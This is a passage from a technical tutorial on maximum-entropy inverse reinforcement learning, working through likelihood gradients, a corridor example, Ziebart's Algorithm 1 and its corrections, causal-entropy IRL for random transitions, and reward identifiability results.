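The derivation gives the form of the distribution but not the values of $\theta$. One could search for values that satisfy the matching constraint. Alternatively, one could take the exponential formula as a statistical model of the demonstrator and choose the weights that make the recorded trajectories most probable, which is maximum likelihood. The two give the same answer. The average log probability of the recorded trajectories is

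$$\ell(\theta) = \theta\cdot\tilde f - \log Z(\theta),$$

so the data enter only through $\tilde f$. To find the slope, differentiate $\log Z$:

$$\nabla\log Z(\theta) = \frac{1}{Z(\theta)}\sum_\zeta f_\zeta\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta} = \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_\zeta, \qquad \nabla\ell(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta\mid\theta)f_\zeta.$$

The gradient is the observed feature counts minus the counts expected under the model. If the demonstrator visits a cell more often than the model predicts, the cell's weight goes up, and if less often, it goes down. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so the counts match, as the constraint of the entropy problem requires.

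The matrix of second derivatives of $\ell$ is minus the covariance matrix of the feature totals. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so $\ell$ is concave. (The literature usually calls the problem convex, which describes $-\ell$.) A gradient method therefore cannot get stuck on a lower local peak, which is an advantage over methods whose result depends on where the search begins. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the same probability, likelihood and gradient, almost unchanged, and builds on them.

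A match also guarantees equal true reward, as Abbeel and Ng showed. In the corridor, the fitted model and the recorded demonstrator both earn $1.5R_1 + 0.9R_2 + 0.6R_3$ on average. The guarantee covers an agent that samples its paths from the fitted distribution, but not one that maximises the fitted reward. Most people want a reward so that an agent can maximise it, and the expected value difference measures how well such an agent does.

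### The corridor solved

When all the weights are zero, the four paths are equally likely, and the expected visits are (2, 0.75, 0.25). The observed visits are (1.5, 0.9, 0.6), so the gradient is

$$(1.5,\ 0.9,\ 0.6) - (2,\ 0.75,\ 0.25) = (-0.5,\ 0.15,\ 0.35).$$

The demonstrator spends less time in cell 1 than a random mover would, and more in cells 2 and 3. The three numbers add up to zero because every path visits three cells. For the same reason, adding a constant $c$ to all the weights multiplies every $e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}$ by $e^{3c}$ and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The data can therefore identify the weights only up to an additive constant, so we can set the weight of cell 1 to 0 and measure the others relative to it.

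A gradient step of size 1 from zero gives (−0.5, 0.15, 0.35), or (0, 0.65, 0.85) after this shift. The new gradient is about (−0.13, 0.01, 0.12). The weight of cell 3 is still too low, so further steps will raise it.

In this example one can also find the end point directly. With $\theta_1 = 0$, the four paths have unnormalised probabilities $e^{\theta_2+\theta_3}$, $e^{\theta_2}$, $e^{\theta_2}$ and 1, which must be in the ratio 12 : 3 : 3 : 2. Hence

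$$e^{\theta_2} = \tfrac{3}{2},\quad e^{\theta_3} = \tfrac{12}{3} = 4,\qquad \theta = (0,\ \ln 1.5,\ \ln 4) \approx (0,\ 0.41,\ 1.39).$$

The partition function is 6 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 1 = 10, and the path probabilities are 60%, 15%, 15% and 10%.

The weights are log-odds. Replacing a visit to cell 1 with a visit to cell 2 multiplies a path's probability by 1.5, the ratio of the 3 right-left trajectories to the 2 left-left ones. Replacing a visit to cell 1 with a visit to cell 3 multiplies it by 4, the ratio of the 12 right-right trajectories to the 3 left-right ones. Right-right differs from left-left by both replacements, so the model makes it 1.5 × 4 = 6 times as probable.

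In the linear programme, the researcher set the size of the reward by choosing the bound $R_{\max}$. Here the size depends on how often the demonstrator lapses. If the demonstrator had strayed from right-right more often, the estimated weights would be closer together. But we cannot tell from the weights how much the demonstrator prefers cell 3 and how carefully it acts on its preferences, because a careless agent with a strong preference can have the same log-odds as a careful agent with a weak one.

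The estimate of 0.41 for cell 2 also rests on only eight trajectories, two of one kind and three of each of two other kinds. If the last trajectory had been right-right instead of left-left, $\theta_2$ would have been $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

### A demonstrator that never lapses

Consistent behaviour is the ideal input for linear IRL, but it causes a problem for maximum-entropy IRL. If all 20 trajectories had been right-right, raising $\theta_3$ would always bring the model's probability of right-right closer to 1 and so raise the likelihood. No finite weights would maximize the likelihood, and a program that follows the gradient would return whatever weights it had reached when it stopped.

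The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. Ziebart and colleagues cite a result of Dudík and Schapire that justifies this penalty. If the features have to match only within some margin of error, the penalty follows from that constraint, and a wider margin for a feature means a stronger penalty on its weight. For their own experiments, Ziebart and colleagues used exponentiated gradient descent, an optimisation method that has a similar effect. With a penalty, the size of the weights in such a case depends on a number that the researcher sets or estimates, as it did in the linear programme.

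### Algorithm 1: expected visits without listing the paths

Computing the observed counts takes one pass through the data. The expected counts are harder to compute because they sum over all paths. Two moves in the corridor give four paths, and 20 moves give over a million. To avoid listing every path, Ziebart and colleagues use a procedure they call Algorithm 1, which works backwards from the end of the path and then forwards from the start. Without wind, it goes as follows.

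1. Backward pass. Let $Z_n(s)$ be the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all paths that start in $s$ and have $n$ moves to go. With no moves left, $Z_0(s) = e^{R(s)}$. With more, $Z_n(s) = \sum_a e^{R(s)}Z_{n-1}(s'_a)$, where $s'_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to.
2. Action probabilities. The probability of $a$ is its share of that sum, $e^{R(s)}Z_{n-1}(s'_a)/Z_n(s)$.
3. Forward pass. Start with the probability of being in each state at the beginning. Use the action probabilities to work out the same thing after one move, after two, and so on.
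4. Add up these probabilities over time. The total for a state is its expected number of visits, and multiplying it by the state's features gives the model's side of the gradient.

At the fitted corridor weights, $e^{R}$ is 1, 1.5 and 4 in the three cells, and the backward pass gives these values.

| Moves left | $Z_n$ in cells 1, 2, 3 | Probability of going right in cells 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
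| 0 | 1, 1.5, 4 | none |
| 1 | 2.5, 7.5, 22 | 0.60, 0.80, 0.73 |
| 2 | 10, 36.75, 118 | 0.75, 0.90, 0.75 |

The value 10 for cell 1 with two moves left is the partition function found above. In the forward pass, the agent starts in cell 1. Its probabilities of being in cells 1, 2 and 3 are (0.25, 0.75, 0) after one move and (0.25, 0.15, 0.6) after two. Summing the probabilities over the three time steps, including the start, gives expected visit counts of (1.5, 0.9, 0.6). These equal the observed counts, so the gradient is zero.

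The action probabilities change with the time left. In cell 1, the agent goes right with a probability of 75% when it has two moves left, but 60% when it has one, because it can no longer reach cell 3. Algorithm 1 as published instead uses the probabilities from the last backward step for the whole forward pass. Here, those are the probabilities for two moves left. Using them throughout would give expected visits of (1.39, 0.94, 0.67), and the program would move away from weights that fit perfectly.

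Ziebart and colleagues designed the procedure for paths of open-ended length. The probabilities converge when the horizon is long enough, so the shortcut matters less for a long drive than for two moves in a corridor. Snoswell and colleagues give an exact version that uses the correct probabilities at each step and accepts recordings of different lengths. Padding the shorter recordings with a dummy state keeps the running time proportional to the length of the longest recording instead of its square.

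Two details in the 2008 text can also cause errors when the method is programmed as printed. The backward pass starts from 1 instead of $e^{R(s)}$, which leaves out the reward of the final state. This is harmless if the final state is a destination with no reward, as in the taxi study, but it gives wrong results in the corridor. The formula for the forward pass mixes up the state the agent leaves and the state it enters. Read literally, it would make the chance of moving from cell 1 to cell 2 depend on how often the agent goes left in cell 2. Maximilian Luz's 2019 seminar slides on the method give the correct indices. For long paths, the exponentials become too large for a computer to store, so Snoswell and colleagues advise working with logarithms.

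In logarithms the backward pass looks familiar. Writing $V_n = \log Z_n$ gives

$$V_n(s) = R(s) + \log\sum_a e^{V_{n-1}(s'_a)}.$$

This is value iteration, the textbook method for computing optimal values, except that $\log\sum\exp$ replaces the maximum over actions. A state's value therefore depends on all its continuations, with the better ones counting for more, instead of only on the best one. Gleave and Toyer say that a demonstrator acting on these values maximises its reward plus the entropy of its choices. This behaviour is called a soft-optimal policy, and in a world without wind it produces the same path probabilities as the 2008 formula.

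### What the method avoids and what it still needs

MaxEnt IRL does not require knowing what the demonstrator would do in a state where nobody has seen it act. The 20 corridor recordings end as soon as the demonstrator reaches cell 3, so they contain no action taken there, and the third row of the policy table would be blank. The original linear programme requires that row, but MaxEnt IRL estimates a weight for cell 3 from how often the demonstrator goes there.

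The recordings also don't have to be consistent. When they included a lapse in cell 2, linear IRL could fit only equal rewards. MaxEnt IRL instead gives every path some probability and treats the rarer ones as less rewarding or as mistakes. Gleave and Toyer consider this important for modelling people, who often act suboptimally in complex tasks.

The method still needs the features and the transition probabilities, which both passes use. It also has to plan again at every gradient step, because changing the weights changes $Z_n$ everywhere. Luz lists this replanning among the method's drawbacks. The linear programme needs no planning once it has the policy table. In the taxi study, the planning has to account for each destination, because each defines a slightly different decision process. Ziebart and colleagues reduced the work by comparing each recorded route with a fixed class of reasonably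 good routes instead of all routes up to some length. This also excluded most circular drives from the comparison.

The choice of paths to include can matter a lot when path length is not fixed. Ziebart and colleagues warn that the partition function $Z$ may be infinite even if every state has a negative reward. In the corridor, suppose a path ends when it reaches cell 3 and each move before that has reward $-c$. The number of possible paths grows by a factor of about 1.62 with each extra move, so $Z$ is finite only if $c$ is above $\ln 1.62 \approx 0.48$. Ziebart and colleagues note that the best-fitting weights always keep $Z$ finite if the recorded trajectories end after finitely many steps.

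### Whole paths or single actions

Several earlier probabilistic methods also let the demonstrator make mistakes, but they put the randomness in each action. The demonstrator works out the best total reward available after each action, $Q^*(s,a)$, and chooses with probability

$$P(a\mid s) \propto e^{Q^*(s,a)}.$$

Ziebart and colleagues use a small road map to show how the action model differs from their path model. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Route 3 leaves A on its own road, while routes 1 and 2 share a first stretch and then separate. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. In the action model, the driver at A takes each of the two equally good roads half the time, and the shared road's half is split evenly again at the fork. Route 3 therefore gets 50%, and routes 1 and 2 get 25% each. The action model gives different percentages for the drive back from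 B to A, although the roads and rewards are the same.

This effect, known as label bias, shifts probability from routes through regions with many forks to routes with few. It can reverse the ranking. If route 3 were worse than the others by 0.3, the action model would give it 43% and each of the better two 29%, while the path model would give it 27% and each of the others about 36.5%. Fitting an action model to a driver who chooses among whole routes would therefore distort the reward, because the model would have to overestimate the reward of roads with many forks to match how often the driver uses them.

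Choosing one road at a time need not be a mistake. In the recursive logit, a model used in transport research, a traveller picks each next road in turn. According to *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022), it is equivalent to a multinomial logit over all paths, in which a path's probability is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2019), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, connect this work with IRL, and *Global path preference and local response* (2023) calls the recursive models closely related to the 2008 method. As *Arc travel time and path choice model estimation subsumed* (2022) explains, one attraction for transport researchers is that they don't have to list alternative routes before estimating the parameters.

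The two models of the road map differ in how the driver values the routes ahead. With $\log\sum\exp$, the shared road at A is worth $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ more than route 3 because it leads to two good routes. The driver therefore takes it two thirds of the time. With $Q^*$, the shared road is worth only as much as the better of its two routes, so having a second one adds no value.

The better model of a real driver depends on whether the driver regards routes 1 and 2 as separate options. If they share only the first hundred metres and then cross different parts of the city, a driver who knows all three routes and has no preference might well use each a third of the time, as the path model predicts. If they are the same motorway with two exits close together, most drivers would see a choice between the motorway and the other road, so the action model's prediction of 50% for route 3 and 25%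 for each of the others is more believable. If the motorway had a third exit, the path model would cut route 3 from 33% to 25%, although nothing about that route had changed, while the action model would leave it at 50%.

The 2008 model does not correct for overlap between alternatives, a problem choice modellers have long known about and have several ways to correct. The path size logit, from 1999, adjusts for overlap in models that compare a list of routes. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) describes the nested recursive logit, which lets the amount of randomness differ from road to road and so allows more realistic switching between similar routes.

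The action model also suits travellers who make decisions along the way. A pedestrian who notices a crowded pavement only on reaching the corner can't have compared complete routes before setting out. *Global path preference and local response* divides the reward into one part for preferences over whole paths and another for what the traveller perceives locally.

The choice of model can greatly affect the estimated reward. Suppose a demonstrator flips a coin to choose each move in the corridor until it happens to reach cell 3. A path of $n$ moves then has probability $2^{-n}$, which equals $e^{-0.69n}$. The path model fits these data perfectly with a reward of $-0.69$ per move, though the demonstrator doesn't mind moving at all. Without this negative reward, long paths would dominate the model's distribution because there are so many of them. The action model fits the same behaviour with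 a reward of zero everywhere, which is the more sensible reading here. However, the path model predicted the Pittsburgh taxi routes slightly better, and a taxi driver with a destination is much more likely to plan whole routes than someone flipping a coin.

### The assumptions in one place

Luz's slides list three assumptions: the transition probabilities are known, the transitions have limited randomness, and the reward is linear in the features. Interpreting the weights as a demonstrator's reward requires several more assumptions.

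- The observer knows where each action leads, and chance has little effect on what the demonstrator does.
- The reward is a weighted sum of features that the researcher has chosen, and it adds up along the path. A preference such as "no more than one toll road per trip" doesn't fit this form unless the state records the tolls already paid.
- The demonstrator takes paths with probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$. Equally good paths are equally likely, however much they overlap, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones.
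- The paths in the partition function are the ones the demonstrator could have taken, with the right length or the right rule for when a path ends.
- One set of weights applies to all the trajectories. Ziebart and colleagues pooled 25 drivers and assumed that their preferences did not depend on the destination.
- The recordings show the states and actions correctly. The taxi data were positions from satellite navigation, which a separate program had to match to roads first.
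- There are enough trajectories for their average feature counts to be close to the demonstrator's true ones.

The recorded trajectories can sometimes contradict the assumption about probabilities. In the corridor, right-left and left-right visit the same cells, so the model must assign them equal probability, and the recorded three of each match that exactly. If the demonstrator had gone right-left six times and left-right never, the feature counts and the fitted weights would have been the same, but under the model the probability that all six trajectories would take the same path is only 1 in 32. The likelihood would also be the same, since it depends on the data only through the feature counts, so an observer would notice the mismatch only by comparing the predicted frequencies of the individual paths with the recorded ones.

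## Random transitions: the approximation in the 2008 method and its corrections

When actions have uncertain results, a path depends on both the demonstrator's choices and chance. MaxEnt IRL has to separate the two because only the choices carry information about the reward.

### The 2008 approximation

Ziebart and colleagues begin by imagining that chance has settled everything in advance. A list $o$ gives the next state for every action the agent might take. Once $o$ is fixed, the world is deterministic, and the exponential formula applies to the paths that are compatible with it. Averaging over all possible lists gives

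$$P(\zeta\mid\theta,T) = \sum_{o\,\ni\,\zeta} P_T(o)\,\frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta,o)},$$

where the sum runs over the lists compatible with path $\zeta$. There are usually far too many lists to add up. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assume that randomness has a limited effect on behaviour and that $Z$ is the same for every list. $Z$ then comes out of the sum, which leaves

$$P(\zeta\mid\theta,T) \approx \frac{e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta,T)}\prod_t T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

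### A gamble

Suppose an agent can decline a bet and receive a reward of 0, or accept it and toss a fair coin, receiving +2 for heads and −4 for tails. The average reward for accepting is −1. The approximate formula gives declining a weight of 1, winning a weight of $\tfrac12 e^{2} \approx 3.69$ and losing a weight of $\tfrac12 e^{-4} \approx 0.01$. The table compares the resulting probabilities with those from the average over lists and from causal-entropy IRL, the correction described below.

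| Model | Declines | Tosses and wins | Tosses and loses | Share of tosses won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 approximation | 21.3% | 78.5% | 0.2% | 99.8% |
| Average over lists | 55.1% | 44.0% | 0.9% | 98.0% |
| Causal entropy | 73.1% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 50% |

In the 2008 approximation, the agent usually takes a bad bet and almost always wins it, which no real agent could do with a fair coin. This happens because the formula multiplies the probability of each path by the exponential of its reward, including the part that depends on the coin, as if the agent could choose how the coin lands.

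The assumption of a constant $Z$ is badly wrong here, since $Z$ is 8.39 if the coin will land heads and 1.02 if it will land tails. But dropping the assumption would not solve the problem, because in the average over lists the agent behaves as if it knew how the coin would land, and so it tosses mainly when it will win.

Gleave and Toyer describe the error as letting the agent choose the outcome of a random transition, with a penalty of only $-\log p$ for an outcome of probability $p$. The penalty is 0.69 for a fair coin, and a large enough reward always outweighs it. In their example, adapted from Ziebart's thesis, a safe route reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps. A shortcut reaches it in one step half the time and otherwise leads to a reward of −100. If rewards count on arrival, the path model favours the shortcut whenever the discount factor is below $1-\ln 2 \approx 0.31$.

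### Causal entropy

Ziebart's correction, published in 2010, changes which entropy the method maximises. The entropy of whole paths has two parts, one from the agent's choices and one from the environment's randomness. Maximising the total would favour a coin toss merely because it adds $\ln 2$ to the second part. Causal entropy keeps only the first part:

$$H_{\text{causal}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[-\sum_t \log \pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

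Causal-entropy IRL looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. "Causal" means that each action may depend on what has already happened but not on future random outcomes.

As before, the multipliers $\theta$ on the matching constraints serve as reward weights. For fixed weights, the remaining problem is to maximise expected reward plus causal entropy. Gleave and Toyer solve it by setting derivatives to zero for all time steps together. Solving it backwards from the last time step is simpler.

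With no moves left, the value of a state is its reward, $V_0(s) = R(s)$. With $n$ moves left, action $a$ is worth

$$Q_n(s,a) = R(s) + \sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{n-1}(s').$$

A discount factor, if there is one, goes in front of the sum. The agent then chooses action probabilities to maximise $\sum_a \pi(a)\,[Q_n(s,a) - \log\pi(a)]$, subject to their adding up to 1. With a multiplier $\mu$ for that condition, the derivative is zero when

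$$Q_n(s,a) - \log\pi(a) - 1 + \mu = 0,$$

so $\pi(a)$ is proportional to $e^{Q_n(s,a)}$. Normalising gives

$$\pi_n(a\mid s) = e^{Q_n(s,a)-V_n(s)},\qquad V_n(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q_n(s,a)}.$$

Substituting these probabilities into the objective gives $V_n(s)$, which is therefore the value to use one step earlier. The equations for $Q_n$ and $V_n$ are the soft Bellman equations, and $\pi_n$ is the soft-optimal policy. The gradient has the same form as before, except that the expected feature totals now come from this policy and the true transition probabilities.

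The 2008 backward pass, written in the same notation, differs only in how it averages over the next state:

$$Q_n^{2008}(s,a) = R(s) + \log\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V_{n-1}(s')}.$$

The logarithm of the average exponential of a set of values is never lower than their ordinary average, and it is higher whenever the values differ. The 2008 method therefore overvalues every action whose possible next states differ in value. For example, it values the coin toss at 1.31 instead of −1.

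### Why the two versions agree without randomness

If each action leads to a single next state, the average in $Q_n$ has only one term, and both equations reduce to $R(s) + V_{n-1}(s')$. The probability of a path under the soft-optimal policy is the product of $e^{Q-V}$ over its steps. Each step contributes $R(s_t) + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$ to the exponent, so the intermediate values cancel, and

$$P(\zeta) = e^{R(s_0)+R(s_1)+\ldots-V(s_0)} = \frac{e^{\text{reward}(\zeta)}}{Z},\qquad Z = e^{V(s_0)}.$$

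This is the 2008 formula. When transitions are random, the terms no longer cancel, because $Q$ contains the average value of the possible next states instead of the value of the state the agent reached.

Gleave and Toyer's version of this result also requires a fixed starting state. If the starting state varies, a formula that normalises over all paths together treats it as something the agent chooses. In the two-move corridor with fitted weights of (0, 0.41, 1.39), the values of $Z$ for starts in cells 1, 2 and 3 were 10, 36.75 and 118. Such a formula would therefore give a 72% probability to starting in cell 3, even if the three starts were equally likely and the correct figure was one third. Normalising separately for each starting state removes this error.

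### What the error does to the estimated reward

Suppose the demonstrator is soft-optimal with the rewards above, 0 for declining, 2 for winning and −4 for losing. It faces two bets with the same prizes, one using the fair coin and the other using a coin that lands heads three times in four, which gives the toss an expected reward of +0.5. The demonstrator accepts the first bet 26.9% of the time and the second 62.2%. An observer records both bets equally often, and enough times that sampling error is negligible.

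Causal-entropy IRL converts these percentages into log-odds of −1 and 0.5. If $w$ and $l$ are the rewards for winning and losing, it has to solve

$$\tfrac12 w + \tfrac12 l = -1,\qquad \tfrac34 w + \tfrac14 l = 0.5,$$

and the only solution is the true one, $w = 2$ and $l = -4$. With the first bet alone, the data would fix only the sum of the two rewards.

Fitting the 2008 formula to the same data, with each bet normalised separately, gives rewards of about −0.14 for winning and −0.36 for losing. The formula treats the result of a toss as if the agent had chosen it. Because the demonstrator loses half its tosses of the fair coin, the estimated penalty for losing is small. An agent that maximised the estimated reward would turn down both bets, including the good one.

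Causal-entropy IRL can still fail to converge when chance skews a small sample. If the only bet is the fair coin and the recordings happen to contain 15 wins and 12 losses, no policy can match both totals. The gradient never reaches zero, and the two weights keep moving apart for as long as the program runs. Gleave and Toyer prove that feature matching and maximum likelihood are equivalent only when the recorded transitions follow the true probabilities, which a finite sample satisfies approximately. Maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions avoids the drift because that likelihood does not depend on how the coin landed.

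### Another way to reach the soft-optimal policy

Economists had derived the same policy by a different argument. In John Rust's model from the late 1980s, the agent always takes the best action, but each action has a random bonus or penalty that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. If these shocks are independent and follow the type I extreme value distribution, the agent's choices look soft-optimal to the observer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* proves that Rust's estimator and causal-entropy IRL are equivalent when the reward is linear in the features.

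The randomness in a soft-optimal policy can therefore reflect factors missing from the data rather than mistakes. For example, a driver may have an unrecorded reason for taking a road that looks worse. The equivalence also makes it possible to use methods from economics that require less computation. These methods estimate the demonstrator's policy directly from the recordings and use it to approximate the soft values, instead of solving the soft Bellman equations at every gradient step.

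### An exact derivation of the 2008 formula

Snoswell and colleagues keep the 2008 formula and give it a rigorous derivation. Let $q(\zeta)$ be the probability of the starting state times the transition probabilities along the path, with no factor for the agent's choices. They look for the path distribution $p$ that stays as close as possible to $q$ while matching the demonstrator's features:

$$\min_p\ \sum_\zeta p(\zeta)\log\frac{p(\zeta)}{q(\zeta)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\zeta p(\zeta)f_\zeta = \tilde f,\qquad \sum_\zeta p(\zeta)=1.$$

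The quantity to minimise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. Setting its derivative to zero, with Lagrange multipliers for the constraints, gives $p(\zeta) = q(\zeta)\,e^{\theta\cdot f_\zeta}/Z$, which is the 2008 formula with the starting probabilities included. This formula is therefore the exact solution to the minimisation problem and doesn't need the assumption that $Z$ is constant.

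The derivation doesn't remove the problem with luck, however, because $p$ may depart from the environment's transition probabilities if it pays for this in divergence. Making a fair coin always land heads costs $\ln 2$, the same price that Gleave and Toyer describe. Suppose we add the requirement that $p$ keep the true transition probabilities. Then $p(\zeta)$ must equal $q(\zeta)$ times the product of the action probabilities, so

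$$\sum_\zeta p(\zeta)\log\frac{p(\zeta)}{q(\zeta)} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\right] = -H_{\text{causal}}(\pi).$$

Minimising the divergence is now the same as maximising causal entropy. The two corrections therefore differ in a single requirement, which every physical agent satisfies.

In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues had already called the 2008 treatment approximate and proposed measuring entropy relative to the uncontrolled dynamics. Their objective resembles that of Snoswell and colleagues, but their recursion averages over the next state inside the exponent, as causal-entropy IRL does. Replacing $Z$ with $\log Z$ on the right-hand side of this recursion gives the soft Bellman equation.

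### Exact gradients

Snoswell and colleagues also show that the published algorithms do not compute the gradient of the 2008 model exactly, which Ziebart confirmed to them. In the gamble, Algorithm 1 uses the 2008 action probabilities, so the agent tosses the coin 79% of the time. Its forward pass then applies the true transition probabilities, which gives 39% wins and 39% losses. The 2008 model, whose likelihood the algorithm is supposed to maximise, gives 78.5% wins and 0.2% losses.

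Their proof that Algorithm 1 doesn't match the model uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. In this world, the algorithm predicts equal visits to all states, whatever the reward, while the 2008 formula predicts more visits to states with more reward. For three states with the corridor weights, the formula gives shares of 15%, 23% and 62%. But a real agent's choices would make no difference here, so it would visit the states equally often, and the approximate algorithm describes its behaviour more accurately than the exact formula.

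The exact algorithm combines two running totals.

1. The forward total $\alpha_t(s)$ is the combined weight of all path beginnings that reach $s$ at time $t$. It starts as the probability of starting in $s$ times $e^{R(s)}$. Each further step multiplies by the transition probability and by $e^{R}$ for the new state.
2. The backward total $\beta_t(s)$ is the combined weight of all ways to continue from $s$ to the end, leaving out the reward of $s$ itself.
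3. The probability of being in $s$ at time $t$ is $\alpha_t(s)\beta_t(s)/Z$. The rest is as in Algorithm 1.

In the corridor, for example, the beginnings that reach cell 2 after one move have a weight of 1.5, and the continuations from there have a weight of 1 + 4 = 5. Since $Z = 10$, the probability of being in cell 2 after one move is $1.5 \times 5 / 10 = 75\%$, the same as in the earlier calculation.

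### Reward recovery in synthetic environments

Snoswell and colleagues tested the exact algorithm on three standard problems from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments.

| Environment | States | Actions | Randomness | Reward depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 500 | 6 | starting state only | state and action |
| FrozenLake | 16 | 4 | transitions | state |
| NChain | 10 | 2 | transitions | state and action |

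For each problem, they computed an optimal policy, sampled trajectories from it, estimated a reward and measured the inverse learning error. They varied the number of trajectories and repeated every test 50 times. In all three environments, the error fell as the number of trajectories rose.

In FrozenLake, where an agent crosses slippery ice and has to avoid holes, the error did not fall to zero. Snoswell and colleagues traced this to the demonstrations, since even an optimal agent reaches the goal in only about 82% of episodes. When they kept only the successful episodes, the error fell to 0.0. As in the gamble, the 2008 formula treats falling into a hole as partly a choice, so removing the falls may have helped by making the data look more like those of an agent that can choose the outcomes of random transitions. Sorting the episodes this way requires knowing which outcomes are good, which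 is part of what IRL is supposed to infer.

They also used 50 unfiltered FrozenLake trajectories to compare the exact algorithm with the 2008 algorithm and Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 revision of it. The ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

| Algorithm | Inverse learning error | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 55.2 ± 18.3 | −133 ± 7.8 |
| 2008 | 634.0 ± 0.0 | −336 ± 31.2 |
| 2010 revision | 596.7 ± 3.9 | −365 ± 33.0 |

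The exact algorithm's error is less than a tenth of the others'. This ratio is easier to interpret than the errors, because the total reward in an episode of the standard game is at most 1, which would limit the sum over 16 states to 16. The 2008 algorithm's error was the same in all 50 repeats, so more data of the same kind would probably not have reduced it. The 2010 revision corrects the mixed-up states in the forward pass, but its error is almost as large.

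This is good evidence that exact gradients matter when fitting the 2008 model. But it comes from one small environment, and all three algorithms in the comparison are based on that model, so we can't tell whether the exact algorithm would do better than causal-entropy IRL. Snoswell and colleagues also point out a mismatch in their scoring. The fitted path distribution corresponds to a policy that changes with the time left, while the inverse learning error evaluates the reward with a policy that stays the same throughout.

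### Does the method assume a short-sighted demonstrator?

Cao and colleagues remark that many IRL methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, one that considers only the immediate reward. They compare the path probabilities in the 2008 formula with those of a soft-optimal agent. The 2008 formula multiplies the transition probabilities by factors $e^{f(s,a)}$, where $f(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a soft-optimal agent, the action probabilities $\pi(a\mid s)$ replace these factors. Matching the two products factor by factor gives $\pi(a\mid s)\propto e^{f(s,a)}$, which has no term for future rewards.

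The corridor shows that this does not hold in general. Let the reward for a move be the fitted weight of the cell it leads to. A short-sighted agent in cell 1 compares $e^{0} = 1$ for left with $e^{0.41} = 1.5$ for right, so it goes right 60% of the time, however many moves it has left. Under the 2008 formula, the backward pass gave a probability of 60% with one move left but 75% with two. Only the product over the whole path has to match, and its normalising constant $Z$ already includes the rewards of all possible futures. The factor-by-factor reading is correct only when $\sum_a e^{f(s,a)}$ is the same in every state, but in the corridor the sums are 2.5, 5 and 5.5.

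Cao and colleagues refer the reader to an Appendix 7.2 for the details, which are in the unnumbered appendix at the end of their paper. It is more careful than the remark and accepts that the path model agrees with a soft-optimal agent when transitions are deterministic. For random transitions, it shows that the path model can reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour perfectly if the reward may depend on the time, state and action. The reward that achieves this is

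$$f_{\text{est}}(t,s,a) = Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s) = \log\pi_t(a\mid s),$$

up to a constant for each time step. A short-sighted agent with this reward would also behave just like the demonstrator, so in random environments the remark does describe a reward that the method can return.

In the two bets, this reward would be −1 for tossing the fair coin and 0.5 for tossing the biased one, relative to declining. It fits perfectly but contains nothing about the prizes. If someone replaced the fair coin with the biased one in the first bet, the demonstrator would accept that bet 62% of the time, but the estimated reward would still predict 27%.

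## What theory says can be identified

The reward $\log\pi$, which fitted both bets without containing the prizes, is one of many rewards that fit the same behavior. Cao and colleagues describe all the rewards that remain possible when an observer has enough data to know a soft-optimal demonstrator's action probabilities exactly. There is one for every way of assigning values to the states.

### Every reward that fits a policy

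Let $\lambda$ be the weight on entropy in the demonstrator's objective, which earlier sections set to 1. (The penalty in the linear programme has the same letter but is unrelated.) Let $\pi$ be a policy that gives every action a positive probability, and let $v$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Theorem 1 of Cao and colleagues states that the reward

$$f(s,a) = \lambda\log\pi(a\mid s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') + v(s)$$

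has $\pi$ as its soft-optimal policy and $v$ as its soft value function, and that no other reward has both.

The proof starts from the soft Bellman equation for this reward:

$$V(s) = \lambda\log\sum_a \exp\left(\frac{f(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')]}{\lambda}\right).$$

If we put $v$ in place of $V$ on the right, the numerator becomes $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. The action probabilities add up to 1, so the whole right-hand side equals $v(s)$, and $v$ is a solution. To see that it is the only one, let $g$ be the difference between another solution and $v$. The equation then gives

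$$e^{g(s)/\lambda} = \sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\gamma\mathbb{E}[g(s')]/\lambda},$$

so $g(s)$ can never be below $\gamma$ times the lowest value of $g$ or above $\gamma$ times its highest value. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, the lowest value cannot be negative and the highest cannot be positive, which leaves $g = 0$. The soft-optimal policy is $e^{(Q-V)/\lambda}$, which is now $\pi$. Solving that last formula for the reward gives $f$ and nothing else, which proves uniqueness.

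Setting $v = 0$ gives $\lambda\log\pi$, the reward from the bets. Other choices of $v$ can give quite different rewards. Suppose a demonstrator in the corridor flips a coin for every move, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$. With $v = 0$, every move has the same reward, $-0.69$, so the demonstrator has no preference between cells. With $v = (0, 1, 0)$, and after adding a constant to remove the common $-0.69$, the agent receives $-0.9$ whenever it enters cell 2 and $1$ whenever it leaves. The reward for leaving comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the penalty for entering, and the agent still flips a coin.

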